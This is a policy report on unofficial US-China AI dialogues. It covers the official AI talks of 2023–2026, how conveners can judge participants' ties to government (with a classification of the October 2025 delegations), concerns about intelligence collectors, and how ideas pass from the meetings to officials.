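# Serving officials, retired officials and independent experts in unofficial AI talks

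## What unofficial AI talks are and who takes part

Unofficial AI talks are meetings at which people from rival states, especially the United States and China, discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) without representing their governments. Think tanks and universities organize most of them. Participants are usually scholars, AI researchers, former diplomats and retired military officers, and occasionally a serving official. They cannot commit their states to anything. Any effect the talks have comes afterwards, when participants pass ideas or information to people who make government decisions, a process specialists call transfer.

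The restart of US-China military talks in 2023 is a fairly clear example. China had broken off direct military contact with the US after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, recalls in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that the Biden administration used unofficial dialogues to float ideas about the level at which the militaries might talk again and what they might discuss. Officials then negotiated over these ideas through formal channels, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their November 2023 summit to resume the talks. This is Beran's own account, and when she gave it she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that runs several such dialogues, so she has some reason to think well of them.

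### Track 1, Track II and Track 1.5

Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, named the two kinds of diplomacy in 1981. "Foreign Policy According to Freud", which he wrote with the psychiatrist William Davidson for the magazine *Foreign Policy*, describes track one as the official business of governments and track two as informal contact between private people from the countries in dispute. The reasoning was partly psychological. Officials have to look firm in front of their own public and prepare for the worst from the other side, so they find it hard to explore what the other side would settle for. Private people can do some of that exploring. Montville saw their work as a help to official diplomacy, not a replacement for it.

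Track I means official talks between governments, and Track II means unofficial talks between people from rival states who do not represent their governments. Newspapers often write Track II as "Track Two".

People use the term Track 1.5 for two different arrangements, and Peter Jones, a former Canadian official who has run many such meetings, covers both in his book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015). In one, officials attend an unofficial meeting in a private capacity. In the other, all the participants are non-officials, but they speak under something close to instructions from their governments. Anyone with the guest list can identify the serving officials, but can't tell whether a professor has instructions. Beran's statement that "We floated some ideas" fits both arrangements, since National Security Council staff may have gone to the dialogues themselves or asked scholars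 to try the ideas out for them. Some practitioners argue that most Track II is really Track 1.5.

In this report, Track 1.5 means unofficial talks in which some participants are serving officials attending in a private capacity. This narrow definition is practical because a convener (the person or institution that organizes a meeting and chooses whom to invite) can usually find out who employs a guest, but it is much harder to find out whether a guest has been given instructions. A meeting of professors is therefore still Track II even if one of them has instructions from a ministry, which would have to be found out separately.

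### Private capacity and the Chatham House Rule

By convention, an official who attends in a private capacity speaks for himself and does not commit his government. Suppose a colonel remarks over dinner that his side could accept a ban on AI in some part of nuclear command. The other side cannot hold his government to the remark at the next official round, and his ministry can disown it if a newspaper prints it. He can make the remark only because it is deniable. But he still answers to the same superior and must still protect secrets. Everyone at the table also knows who employs him and will listen for his ministry's views despite the convention.

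Many conveners also use the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it in 1927. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else was there. A participant can therefore brief a ministry on the substance of the talks. This takes some care after a small meeting, because a phrase like "a Chinese specialist on nuclear command" may identify the speaker. The rule has no legal force, and a convener's main sanction is to stop inviting people who break it.

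Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, joined several unofficial AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Sacks told KPBS that participants can be more candid about sensitive issues there and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. This privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the guest list afterward, because they often have only what the convener chose to publish.

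### Official talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The usefulness of an unofficial meeting depends a good deal on what the governments are doing at the time. Biden and Xi agreed to open an official dialogue on AI at the 2023 summit that restarted the military talks, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, supported by the agencies for science, planning, the internet and industry. China's usual negotiators on AI governance did not lead, which Geopolitechs takes as a sign that Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the relationship. The American side complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side complained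 about controls on chip exports. They issued separate accounts rather than a joint statement.

In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Accounts of the agreement's origin differ. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by the Beijing organization Concordia AI, attributes it to the Geneva talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial dialogue on military AI, told KPBS that it was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". Both may be partly right. The newsletter relies on the order of events and Shanahan on his own experience, and neither traces the idea from a particular meeting to a particular official.

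The two governments held no further official session on AI for two years. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, they dealt with AI mostly by arguing over chips and computing power. Unofficial dialogues continued, and for much of that period they were the only organized discussions of AI risks between Americans and Chinese.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May 2026, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan on 19 May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. The first session took place about four months after the Beijing meeting, in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism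 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had held earlier AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

Days later, Xi made a state visit to Washington. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two governments described the results similarly, as a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits with its next exchange in November, though the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

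The change of leadership between Geneva and the new dialogue matters when choosing participants. Diplomats and national security staff led the 2024 Geneva talks. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Bessent as chairs of the September session. A retired diplomat with good friends in the State Department could easily have reached the people who prepared Geneva, but those friends may have little contact with a dialogue that the Treasury runs.

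Reports differ on whether the incident channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), broadcast in early October, that as he understood it the channel was already running. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke in November of a direct alert channel that the two sides had yet to create. Bessent's statement deserves more weight because it is later and he leads the American side, while Rudd was passing on what he had heard. Even if a channel exists, it may not be used. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, an American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart over the crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

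Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying more loosely that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

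The presidents did discuss AI in November, but the session between their officials was separate. 聯合新聞網 gave its date as 27 November and said preparations were under way within the trade mechanism. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. It is unclear whether the delegations met on the 27th, so anyone planning an unofficial meeting around the official calendar should check that date first.

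Other US–China contacts had increased by then. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, lists two meetings of military working groups in November, one in Washington on crisis communication and one in Shanghai on unsafe encounters, and reports that the fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year was expected within days. During the two-year gap, a convener could justify an unofficial AI dialogue simply because there was no official one. That case is weaker now, and the better reason to meet is to prepare or test ideas for the official talks.

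### How many unofficial dialogues there are, and who attends

Concordia AI counts twelve Track II dialogues between China and the West. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who researched the subject as a fellow at GovAI, a research institute on AI policy, cites the figure without the criteria behind it, so it can only be treated as approximate. "The West" includes Europe, and there may well be fewer dialogues strictly between the United States and China. A series that meets twice a year might be counted once or once per meeting. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, runs a dialogue with China on economics that covers AI among other subjects, and a counter could reasonably leave it out. The same doubt applies to Track 1.5 meetings, and some conveners never announce their meetings.

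American conveners are mostly think tanks and non-profit bodies such as the National Committee. Chinese ones include university centres, among them Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. They draw on four kinds of participant:

- A serving official is someone whom a government now employs, including a military officer.
- A government adviser has another main job and holds a current advisory post with a government, for example a professor who sits on a ministry's expert committee.
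- A retired official has left government service, whether by retirement, resignation or a change of administration. Beran and Shanahan belong here.
- An independent expert has no current or past government post and no instructions from a government.

Conveners also invite some "future influentials", participants they expect to hold influential posts later. These participants may come from any of the groups above. Some people do not fit neatly into one group, and a researcher at a state think tank in Beijing can be particularly hard to place.

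Government support also affects attendance. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages less with these dialogues than its predecessors did. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said they need some support from both governments to work at all.

There is a little evidence that participants' views of what talks can achieve vary with their backgrounds. Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate twelve topics for an official AI safety dialogue, from 1 to 5, on how feasible progress was and how much it would matter. Seven were former US officials with experience of official talks with China, and six worked in AI safety or on its unofficial dialogues. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. These were nuclear risk and the use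 of new models to fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. This is very weak evidence because the sample was small and came from Kimmel's contacts and referrals. It is also unclear from the poll whether the former officials know better what Beijing will accept or are judging 2026 by the frustrations of earlier years.

Conveners of unofficial AI talks look for access, meaning the ability to reach people who now make or shape government decisions, and candour, meaning how far participants can depart from the official position and say what they think. They also need people who know their government's current thinking and people who understand how AI systems work and fail. A serving ministry official has access and current knowledge, but usually less candour. An AI researcher who has never worked for a government may speak freely about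 how models fail but know nobody in office who would listen. For each meeting, the convener has to decide which ties to government are worth having and what to give up to get them.

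## Finding out how close a candidate is to a government

A job title is a poor guide to a person's ties to a government, because a former official and someone who has never worked for any government can hold the same one. Admiral Dennis Blair led the American side of an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy in October 2025. The published list of participants lists him only as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina, but he used to be director of national intelligence, the official who oversees all the American intelligence agencies. Zhou Bo, a senior fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is a retired senior colonel who ran an office in the Defence Ministry, according to CISS's *Zhou Bo*. Lyu Jinghua, a guest researcher at CISS, worked at the army's Academy of Military Science until she retired as a colonel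 in 2016, according to HD Centre's *Jinghua Lyu*, a staff page of a Swiss mediation organization.

### Questions to ask each candidate

A convener learns more by asking six plain questions and checking the answers against what employers and governments publish.

- Who employs you, and who pays you? The main salary may come from a university while a ministry pays for a research project, so ask about every source of income. In China, someone who works for an organ of the Communist Party counts as a serving official too. A salary from a public university is not enough, or Blair's chair at a state university would make him one.
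- Who had to approve your attendance? An American professor can usually just come, while a serving official needs permission. Chinese participants attend only with the party's permission, according to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a paper by a charity that funds such dialogues. For a Chinese candidate it is therefore more useful to ask which office gave permission, and whether it also read his paper.
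- Has anyone asked you to raise a point or avoid one? Officials do float ideas through participants, and a candidate whom they have asked may not admit it. The same phrase from several members of a delegation is a fair hint of instructions. A prepared text is a weak one, since people also read aloud because they are nervous or want the official position on record before they talk freely at dinner.
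- Whom will you brief afterwards? Most participants brief someone, and there is nothing improper about it. A candidate who can name the office is more useful than one who says that he has "good contacts".
- When did you leave office, and from which post? Access fades after a person leaves, and in Washington it can vanish when the other party takes over.
- Which advisory posts and security clearances do you still hold? A clearance lets someone see secret material, and it also means that he has to steer around whole subjects.

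It helps to ask both sides the same questions, because Chinese guests will notice if only they are questioned, and Americans' government ties can be just as complicated. It also helps to note beside each answer whether it rests on a document, the candidate's word or a guess, and to ask again before the next meeting, because people change jobs.

It helps to look up Chinese candidates in Chinese as well, because English lists can leave out posts. The English list for the October 2025 dialogue gives Li Wei three company posts. The Chinese text of the same list adds three posts in industry associations, including vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The translator also split the name of the Communication University of China, where another delegate teaches, so a search for the English title would find nothing.

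### American ties

Serving officials are the easiest group to identify, though it isn't always clear which agency they belong to. National Security Council staff are often on loan from another department, so a convener should ask for both their current post and their home agency. Someone on loan from the State Department, for example, will probably go back there.

Part-time advisers are harder to classify. American law (section 202 of title 18 of the US Code) defines a special government employee as someone the government takes on for temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for at most 130 days in any 365. Many have another main job, so this report counts them as government advisers, although the law treats them as employees and holds them to ethics rules. David Sacks ran AI policy at the White House as a special government employee. According to press reports cited in Asia Society's *A Pragmatic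 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, he stepped down at the 130-day limit in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A convener who read only that he had left the White House job would have listed him as a former official, but he still held an advisory post, and Asia Society calls him "still influential".

The presidential council is one of many federal advisory committees. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires most of them to publish their membership, and the General Services Administration keeps a public database that a convener can search by name. Some members are special government employees, and others represent an industry or interest group. The Act exempts committees of the Central Intelligence Agency, so a search with no results does not prove that a candidate has no advisory role.

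Private contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, so a physicist at Los Alamos is usually not a federal employee. But the work can be as secret as any in government. Asia Society reports that since April 2024 the laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, have tested models from the AI company Anthropic in a Top Secret environment to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. A convener does best to treat a laboratory scientist as a serving official, because the scientist will need permission to travel and may have to keep quiet about the parts of this work that most interest the other side.

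Former officials often use their newest title, as Blair does. Their current employer's biography usually mentions the old post, and the official archive of the administration they served in can confirm it. Security clearances require a separate question, because some people keep one through consulting work long after they leave government.

Engineers at AI companies hold no government post, but some deal with the government every week. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate advanced models. An engineer who handles those evaluations can still be an independent expert if he has no instructions from the government, but a Chinese participant would want to know about the arrangement.

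### Chinese ties

Ministry officials in China may hold party posts that matter more than their government ones. Zhuang Rongwen heads the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services, and is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. A convener should therefore check for both kinds of post, though party membership alone doesn't indicate a government post.

State Council counsellors are senior figures whom the premier appoints to advise the government for a fixed term. They usually have another career and count as government advisers only until the term ends. Wang Huiyao, who heads the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, used this title for years. A briefing from the November 2025 Hongqiao International Economic Forum calls him a former counsellor, a difference of one character in Chinese. Someone relying on an old English biography would still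 list him as an adviser. The Commerce Ministry hosted the session where he spoke, so he evidently still gets official invitations.

Some Chinese research institutes belong to the Foreign Ministry, while others only work with it. The China Institute of International Studies belongs to the ministry, so its staff are best treated as serving officials. An institute at Fudan University in Shanghai has a looser tie. The university's *CAI Cuihong* (2022), a profile of a professor of international relations, appears under a heading that gives the institute's status as a "Key Cooperative Research Institute for Policy Studies" of the Foreign Ministry for 2025 to 2027. The profile does not show that Cai herself writes for the ministry, so a convener would have to ask her.

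The army has its own institutes, above all the Academy of Military Science, where many researchers are serving officers. Some officers keep ties to the army after they retire. Peking University's *YAO Yunzhu* (2024) introduces Yao as a retired major general, an emeritus director at the academy and a senior consultant to the secretariat of the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, the Chinese military's annual security conference. Her current advisory role should weigh more than her retirement when a convener judges how freely she can speak.

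Professors vary most in how close they are to a government. Asia Society writes that China's Foreign Ministry has little technical capacity of its own and depends heavily on outside experts, including those at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's founding dean, Xue Lan, is a government adviser because he chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Its honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a retired official who served as a vice minister. A junior colleague's status depends on whether she has a government appointment of her own.

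### Are Chinese participants closer to their government?

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections on average than their American counterparts, in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They reason that the Chinese government probably has more political influence over universities and companies than the American government, and that it plays a larger part in building advanced AI. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading model developer funded by the central and city governments. They could find no clear American equivalent.

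This expectation comes from how the two systems work rather than from a count of anyone's ties, but it is plausible. The gap has probably narrowed since 2023 for employees of American AI companies, because those companies now let government evaluators test their models. Asia Society notes that such cooperation feeds a belief in Beijing that the leading American laboratories are becoming part of the national-security state. A Chinese participant may therefore wonder how close an OpenAI engineer is to the government, much as an American wonders about a Tsinghua professor.

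Guest and colleagues do not think anyone should exclude Chinese participants for this reason, and they point out that Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons were also closer to their government than the Americans were. They expect the difference to limit what Chinese participants can say and to affect how others interpret it. A Chinese professor who repeats the official line tells his listeners little about his own opinion, though he may explain the position more clearly than an official would. If he departs from the line, he may be speaking his mind or passing on something a ministry wants Americans to hear. His remarks are worth reporting home in either case, as long as the report includes what the convener knows about his ties to the government and does not assume which explanation is right.

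Exclusion would also defeat the purpose of the talks, and Founders Pledge recommends against funding any dialogue that is completely cut off from policymaking.

People tend to overestimate what a well-connected participant can do. Guest and colleagues advise conveners to make sure that participants understand the limits of each other's influence, or at least know that it may be small. Suppose a researcher at an AI company says that models ought to undergo outside tests before release, and a month later her company releases one without them. Listeners will feel deceived if they thought she spoke for the company, but not if they knew she ran a team of six. Others may also think a participant who won't promise anything is unwilling when she only lacks the authority. Conveners can deal with much of this by asking participants at the opening session to say whom they can reach and what they cannot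 decide.

### Undeclared ties and intelligence collectors

Some participants work for an intelligence service and do not say so. An interviewee told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. The interviewee is anonymous and the paper does not name the dialogues, so readers cannot tell from this how common collectors are. Several organizers did tell the charity that both sides expect some information gathering and some briefing of governments afterwards.

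A former American official who took part in a US–China dialogue on AI and biological risks told the news site DefenseScoop that he was sure every meeting had someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. He seemed untroubled by this because he wanted the Chinese government to have the information, and a collector's report would get it there faster. Founders Pledge takes a similar view and adds that a government that sends collectors evidently thinks the dialogue is worth the effort.

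A participant with intelligence ties can pass on accurate and useful information. In 1967 Antonín Šnejdárek, a Czech involved in both Pugwash and his country's intelligence service, told Henry Kissinger that Moscow worried about the United States and China drawing closer together. Kissinger became national security adviser two years later and pursued closer relations with China, though Founders Pledge does not claim that he needed the tip.

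The argument holds for reassurance but not for technical detail. An American who explains why a defence programme is not a threat benefits if the explanation reaches Beijing. But an engineer who explains how a model got past its safeguards may be giving an intelligence service something it can use. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers prohibit sharing technical specifics and invite people who are likely to comply.

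The six questions won't expose a trained intelligence officer. Some signs justify another look, such as a gap of several years in a biography or an institute with no publications. But a convener who accuses a guest on that basis may be wrong and will probably lose the dialogue. It is safer to assume that anything said in the room will reach both governments and to prepare participants for that. Before the meeting, the convener can tell them that some of the people they meet may have more than one role and may report everything. Right afterwards, the convener can debrief them and go through any claims that sounded false or exaggerated. An exaggerated account of a military AI system, for example, could worsen the military competition that the meeting was meant to ease. Founders Pledge also recommends asking for evidence on the spot, marking unsupported claims in any briefing to officials, and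 comparing what Chinese participants have said in different dialogues.

American participants should expect suspicion in return. The same former official said that people like him see old colleagues afterwards and "basically debrief over a beer".

### The October 2025 delegations

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund, held the eighth round of their Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The conveners' delegation lists, published in the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), name 16 Chinese members and 8 Americans, although the National Committee generally describes the series as evenly divided between the two sides. The introduction mentions former officials, but none of the 24 printed titles includes a past or present post in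 a ministry, a government department or the armed forces.

The table below classifies people by their careers where these are on public record, and otherwise by their printed titles. It counts people with no known government post as independent experts. This label is provisional because some of them may hold advisory posts that the lists omit.

| Category | Chinese delegation | American delegation |
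|---|---|---|
| Serving official | 0 | 0 |
| Government adviser | 0 confirmed | 0 confirmed |
| Retired official | 2: Xu Lin, Hao Yeli | 4: Dennis Blair, Stephen Orlins, Paul Triolo, Naomi Wilson |
| Independent expert (provisional), university | 7: Cai Yimao, Tu Xinquan, Wang Chunhui, Xu Peixi, Zhang Weizhi, Xiao Qian, Liang Zheng | 1: Graham Webster |
| Independent expert (provisional), state academy | 2: Gong Ke, Qu Qiang | 0 |
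| Independent expert (provisional), industry association | 2: Peng Lihui, Wang Junjie | 0 |
| Independent expert (provisional), company | 2: Li Wei, Wang Hongmei | 3: Clifford Chiu, Ryan Cunningham, Yancy Molnar |
| Independent expert (provisional), other institute | 1: Wen Zhumu | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

The meeting fits its Track II name because neither list includes a known serving official. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes the careers of the two leaders, Blair and Xu Lin, on its page about the series. Xu came from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Orlins, the National Committee's president, was a lawyer at the State Department in the late 1970s, so long ago that a convener can learn almost nothing about him from the label "former official". Triolo spent more than 25 years in the US government before becoming a consultant,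 and Wilson worked at the Department of Homeland Security before joining the technology industry's trade association.

Hao Yeli's entry is the most misleading. Both language versions describe her as a member of an expert committee at the China Electronics Chamber of Commerce and give her doctorate, but she is a retired major general. According to GigaLaw's *Ex-Chinese Commander Criticizes U.S. Internet Policy* (2015), she had been deputy head of the army department responsible for offensive electronic warfare. Schneier (2018), in *Article from a Former Chinese PLA General on Cyber Sovereignty*, lists her as chair of the Guanchao Cyber Forum and vice-president of the China Institute for Innovation and Development Strategy. The forum was the Chinese partner when this dialogue began in 2019, and the institute was a partner in 2020 and 2021. Veterans of the series would have known who she was,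 but a first-time American guest with only the list might have taken her for a trade expert. A web search can also make a retired official look like a serving one. Benton's *Chinese Official Faults US Internet Security Policy* calls her a current official in its headline and a former one in its text.

Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng are deputy heads of the Tsinghua institute that the Foreign Ministry relies on. Xiao also moderated sessions at a 2026 policy dialogue on AI for APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, according to CISS's *APEC Policy Dialogue on Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence for Innovative Growth*. She is clearly used to official business, but neither she nor Liang has a confirmed advisory post. Either would move up to government adviser if they sat on an official committee, and asking them would settle whether they do.

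Gong Ke and Qu Qiang work under national academies that report to the State Council, China's cabinet. Both are scholars, and it is unclear whether they also advise a ministry. Peng Lihui and Wang Junjie run industry associations, which in China have often worked under a ministry's supervision, so a convener would want to know who appointed them. Wen Zhumu is the hardest to classify. The list describes him as executive dean of the "801 Institute of Cyberspace Security", but the name doesn't show who owns or funds it. That isn't evidence against him, but a convener should look up his employer first.

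Half of the American delegation is confirmed to have worked for its government, compared with an eighth of the Chinese delegation. If the seven doubtful Chinese members just named all turned out to be government advisers, the Chinese figure would rise to 9 of 16, slightly above the American one. We therefore can't tell from the lists whether Chinese participants are closer to their government. American careers are also much easier to trace, which probably explains part of the gap.

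The lists don't show who heard about the discussions afterwards, but other pages partly do. The National Committee says that it and the Green Fund share the agreement from each round with the relevant offices in both governments. On 11 and 12 November, two weeks after the meeting, Orlins met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who later chaired the Chinese side of the official AI dialogue, and Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu in Beijing, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025). The National Committee reports that these talks covered economics, trade and investment, and does not mention the digital economy agreement. Orlins had been out of government for more than four decades by then, and he owed this access to his current job and its contacts.

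Conveners could save readers much of this searching by listing participants' former posts next to their current ones. Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance's *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026) does this for the heads of both delegations: Tu Guangshao, a former executive vice mayor of Shanghai, and Charlene Barshefsky, a former US Trade Representative.

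## Inviting serving officials and government advisers

Serving officials are usually the fastest way to get what people say at an unofficial meeting into a government, because they already work there. But they tend to speak carefully, and their presence can make others careful too. A convener can often get much of this access to government without having an official attend the whole meeting.

### How messages travel

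Serving officials can pass on what they hear at unofficial talks more quickly than outsiders can. If an American official hears on Tuesday that Chinese researchers have started to worry about AI models that can break into computer networks without help, she can send a note that evening to the colleagues who cover China and cyber security. One of them might ask an analyst whether it fits with other reports, and by Friday it may be in a briefing paper. A professor who hears the same remark has to find the right official, get an appointment and persuade him that it matters. A short primer from the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded to work on conflicts abroad, advises officials to take what they learn back to their agencies and asks everyone else to share it with officials.

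A dialogue is only one source of information. Founders Pledge gives the example of analysts comparing what participants say about large AI projects with what the analysts know about purchases of computing hardware.

Messages also go the other way. Suppose officials in Washington would like each government to name one office that receives reports of AI accidents, but don't want to propose it yet because a public refusal would be embarrassing. They ask a participant to raise it as his own idea, or an official raises it as a personal thought. The participant then tells them how the other side reacted. If the reaction was good, diplomats can propose the idea formally, and if it was bad, they can drop it without anyone admitting whose it was. Someone interviewed by Founders Pledge called these ideas "trial balloons". The Chinese participants may have to consult Beijing before reacting, so a useful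 answer may not come until the next meeting.

Unofficial talks have had some success both with and without officials in the room. Officials who don't attend can ask someone they trust to float an idea and report back, according to *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), a Princeton study that drew on interviews with 80 organizers and participants. In the 1995 Stockholm talks between Israelis and Palestinians, both teams worked closely with senior officials at home. They reached an understanding of what a final agreement would involve, though formal negotiations did not follow. The organizers of talks on Transdniestra, a breakaway region of Moldova, instead held unofficial meetings for the formal negotiators themselves, and principles from those meetings later led to several joint declarations.

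Allen and colleagues warn that a proposal floated unofficially can leak and distract from the formal talks. Private Americans also need to keep their own government informed, because the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorized negotiations with foreign governments a crime.

### Restarting the military talks, 2022–23

In August 2022 China cancelled calls between US and Chinese regional commanders, the two countries' regular defence policy talks and their consultations on safety at sea. American officials wanted these contacts back and had to work out which to ask for and at what rank. Sarah Beran told KPBS that her side tried out these questions in Track II talks before the formal negotiations that led to the agreement of 15 November 2023.

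Her account does not give the dialogue's name, its date or the Chinese reaction, so it is hard to say how much difference floating the idea made. American officials were also asking openly. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, raised the subject in Beijing in June 2023 but did not get an agreement. China may have found it easier to agree after October 2023, when it dismissed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions. The unofficial talks probably helped officials find a form of contact that both sides could accept, but there is less reason to think they persuaded Beijing to resume contact at all.

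### Chinese fears of an attack, 2020

The other case comes from a former American policymaker who worked at the Pentagon in 2020 and spoke anonymously to Founders Pledge. The policymaker said Chinese officials feared an American attack so much that they "sent signals through some of our track 2 dialogues and track 1.5s". The signals reached the Pentagon, and its leaders called their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming.

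Public accounts describe a different route. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told the Senate on 28 September 2021 that "concerning intelligence" had prompted his two calls to his Chinese counterpart, according to Axios' *Milley says top Trump officials knew of calls to Chinese counterpart* (2021). Three people familiar with the events told Axios, for *Mark Milley's crisis*, that Pentagon officials saw intelligence in mid-October 2020 that the Chinese were worried about a surprise strike. They said Mark Esper, the defence secretary, had his policy office send a reassuring message and postponed a military exercise in Asia until after the American election. The message went to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, about a week before Milley's first call on 30 October, according to Good Morning America.

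The sources in *Mark Milley's crisis* credit intelligence and do not mention unofficial dialogues. The dates don't match either, because Founders Pledge puts the episode in the summer. The accounts could still both be true, since participants may have heard the fears first, or the intelligence reports may have drawn partly on what participants had heard.

People disagree about whether there was a serious scare. Former senior officials told The Washington Times (2021) that the president and his aides would have received an urgent warning if intelligence agencies had learned of a possible conflict with China. A Chinese military source told the South China Morning Post that the army had a slightly different worry, that Washington was trying to provoke it into retaliating.

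This is one anonymous recollection, published by a charity that funds such dialogues, and the public record supports its account of the fears better than its account of the route. It is still useful because the person worked in the department that received the message. Neither this account nor Beran's shows that a serving official had to attend the meeting. In both, it clearly mattered that someone there could reach officials who would listen.

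### Why officials speak guardedly

Officials often arrive with instructions, which can cover the coffee breaks as well as the sessions. In June 2016 Sung Kim, the American special representative for North Korea policy, was due at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing that a North Korean delegation was also attending. Before it opened, a State Department spokesman announced that Kim would not meet the North Koreans separately (UPI, 2016), so the other participants would have known this in advance.

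Founders Pledge reports that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions, where others can easily monitor them.

Officials may also be wary of colleagues from their own government. A Chinese official may worry less about the Americans across the table than about an official from another ministry, who will write his own report. American officials have the same problem when two agencies that disagree about export controls both send someone.

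Frank remarks can also damage a career. When a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa revealed Milley's calls in 2021, Senator Marco Rubio urged Biden to fire him. Milley had made the calls on duty, and he testified that he had coordinated them with the defence secretary's staff. An official who offers a similar reassurance at a think tank's meeting has much less protection. Allen and colleagues add that American officials who join unofficial talks may face a backlash from Congress if their participation becomes public.

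Secrecy especially limits what officials can say about AI. An official who knows how her government tests models for military use can't easily join in when others guess about it, because her own guess might confirm something secret. She may therefore say less than anyone else at the table.

### What makes officials more candid

Nearly every organizer and participant whom Founders Pledge interviewed stressed meeting in person, and many mentioned side conversations or progress "at the bar". Nobody is expected to read a prepared statement over dinner, so a convener can collect the official statements in writing beforehand, keep the opening session short and leave long breaks. Founders Pledge also favours comfortable hotels, shared meals and funding that brings the same people back for several years. Organizers benefit from comfortable hotels themselves, but the case for bringing the same people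 back is convincing, because few officials will take a risk with someone they have just met.

The private-capacity convention also helps. Jennifer Staats, a specialist at the institute, writes in USIP's primer that it lets officials go beyond their talking points and try out new ideas. She also writes that discussion can be more open when no officials are present. The two points are consistent, because an official attending in a private capacity is freer than he would be at a negotiation but probably still less free than a professor.

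The wording of questions also matters. An official asked for his government's position on sharing AI incidents will state that position, but if he is asked "What would any government find hardest about sharing AI incidents?", he can talk about his own ministry without naming it. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, recommend inviting people of equivalent rank from each side, and Founders Pledge repeats the advice. A junior American opposite a Chinese vice minister will probably listen politely and contribute little.

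### The rules for American officials

An American official who wants to attend must follow general rules on speaking, payment and foreign contacts. The State Department's rules on speaking, revised on 2 September 2026, do not mention Track II. They apply to any communication meant for an audience that includes members of the public, and even to an employee's presence at such an event. Guests from think tanks are members of the public, so a convener should assume that a closed dialogue counts. If an employee disagrees, the reviewing office decides.

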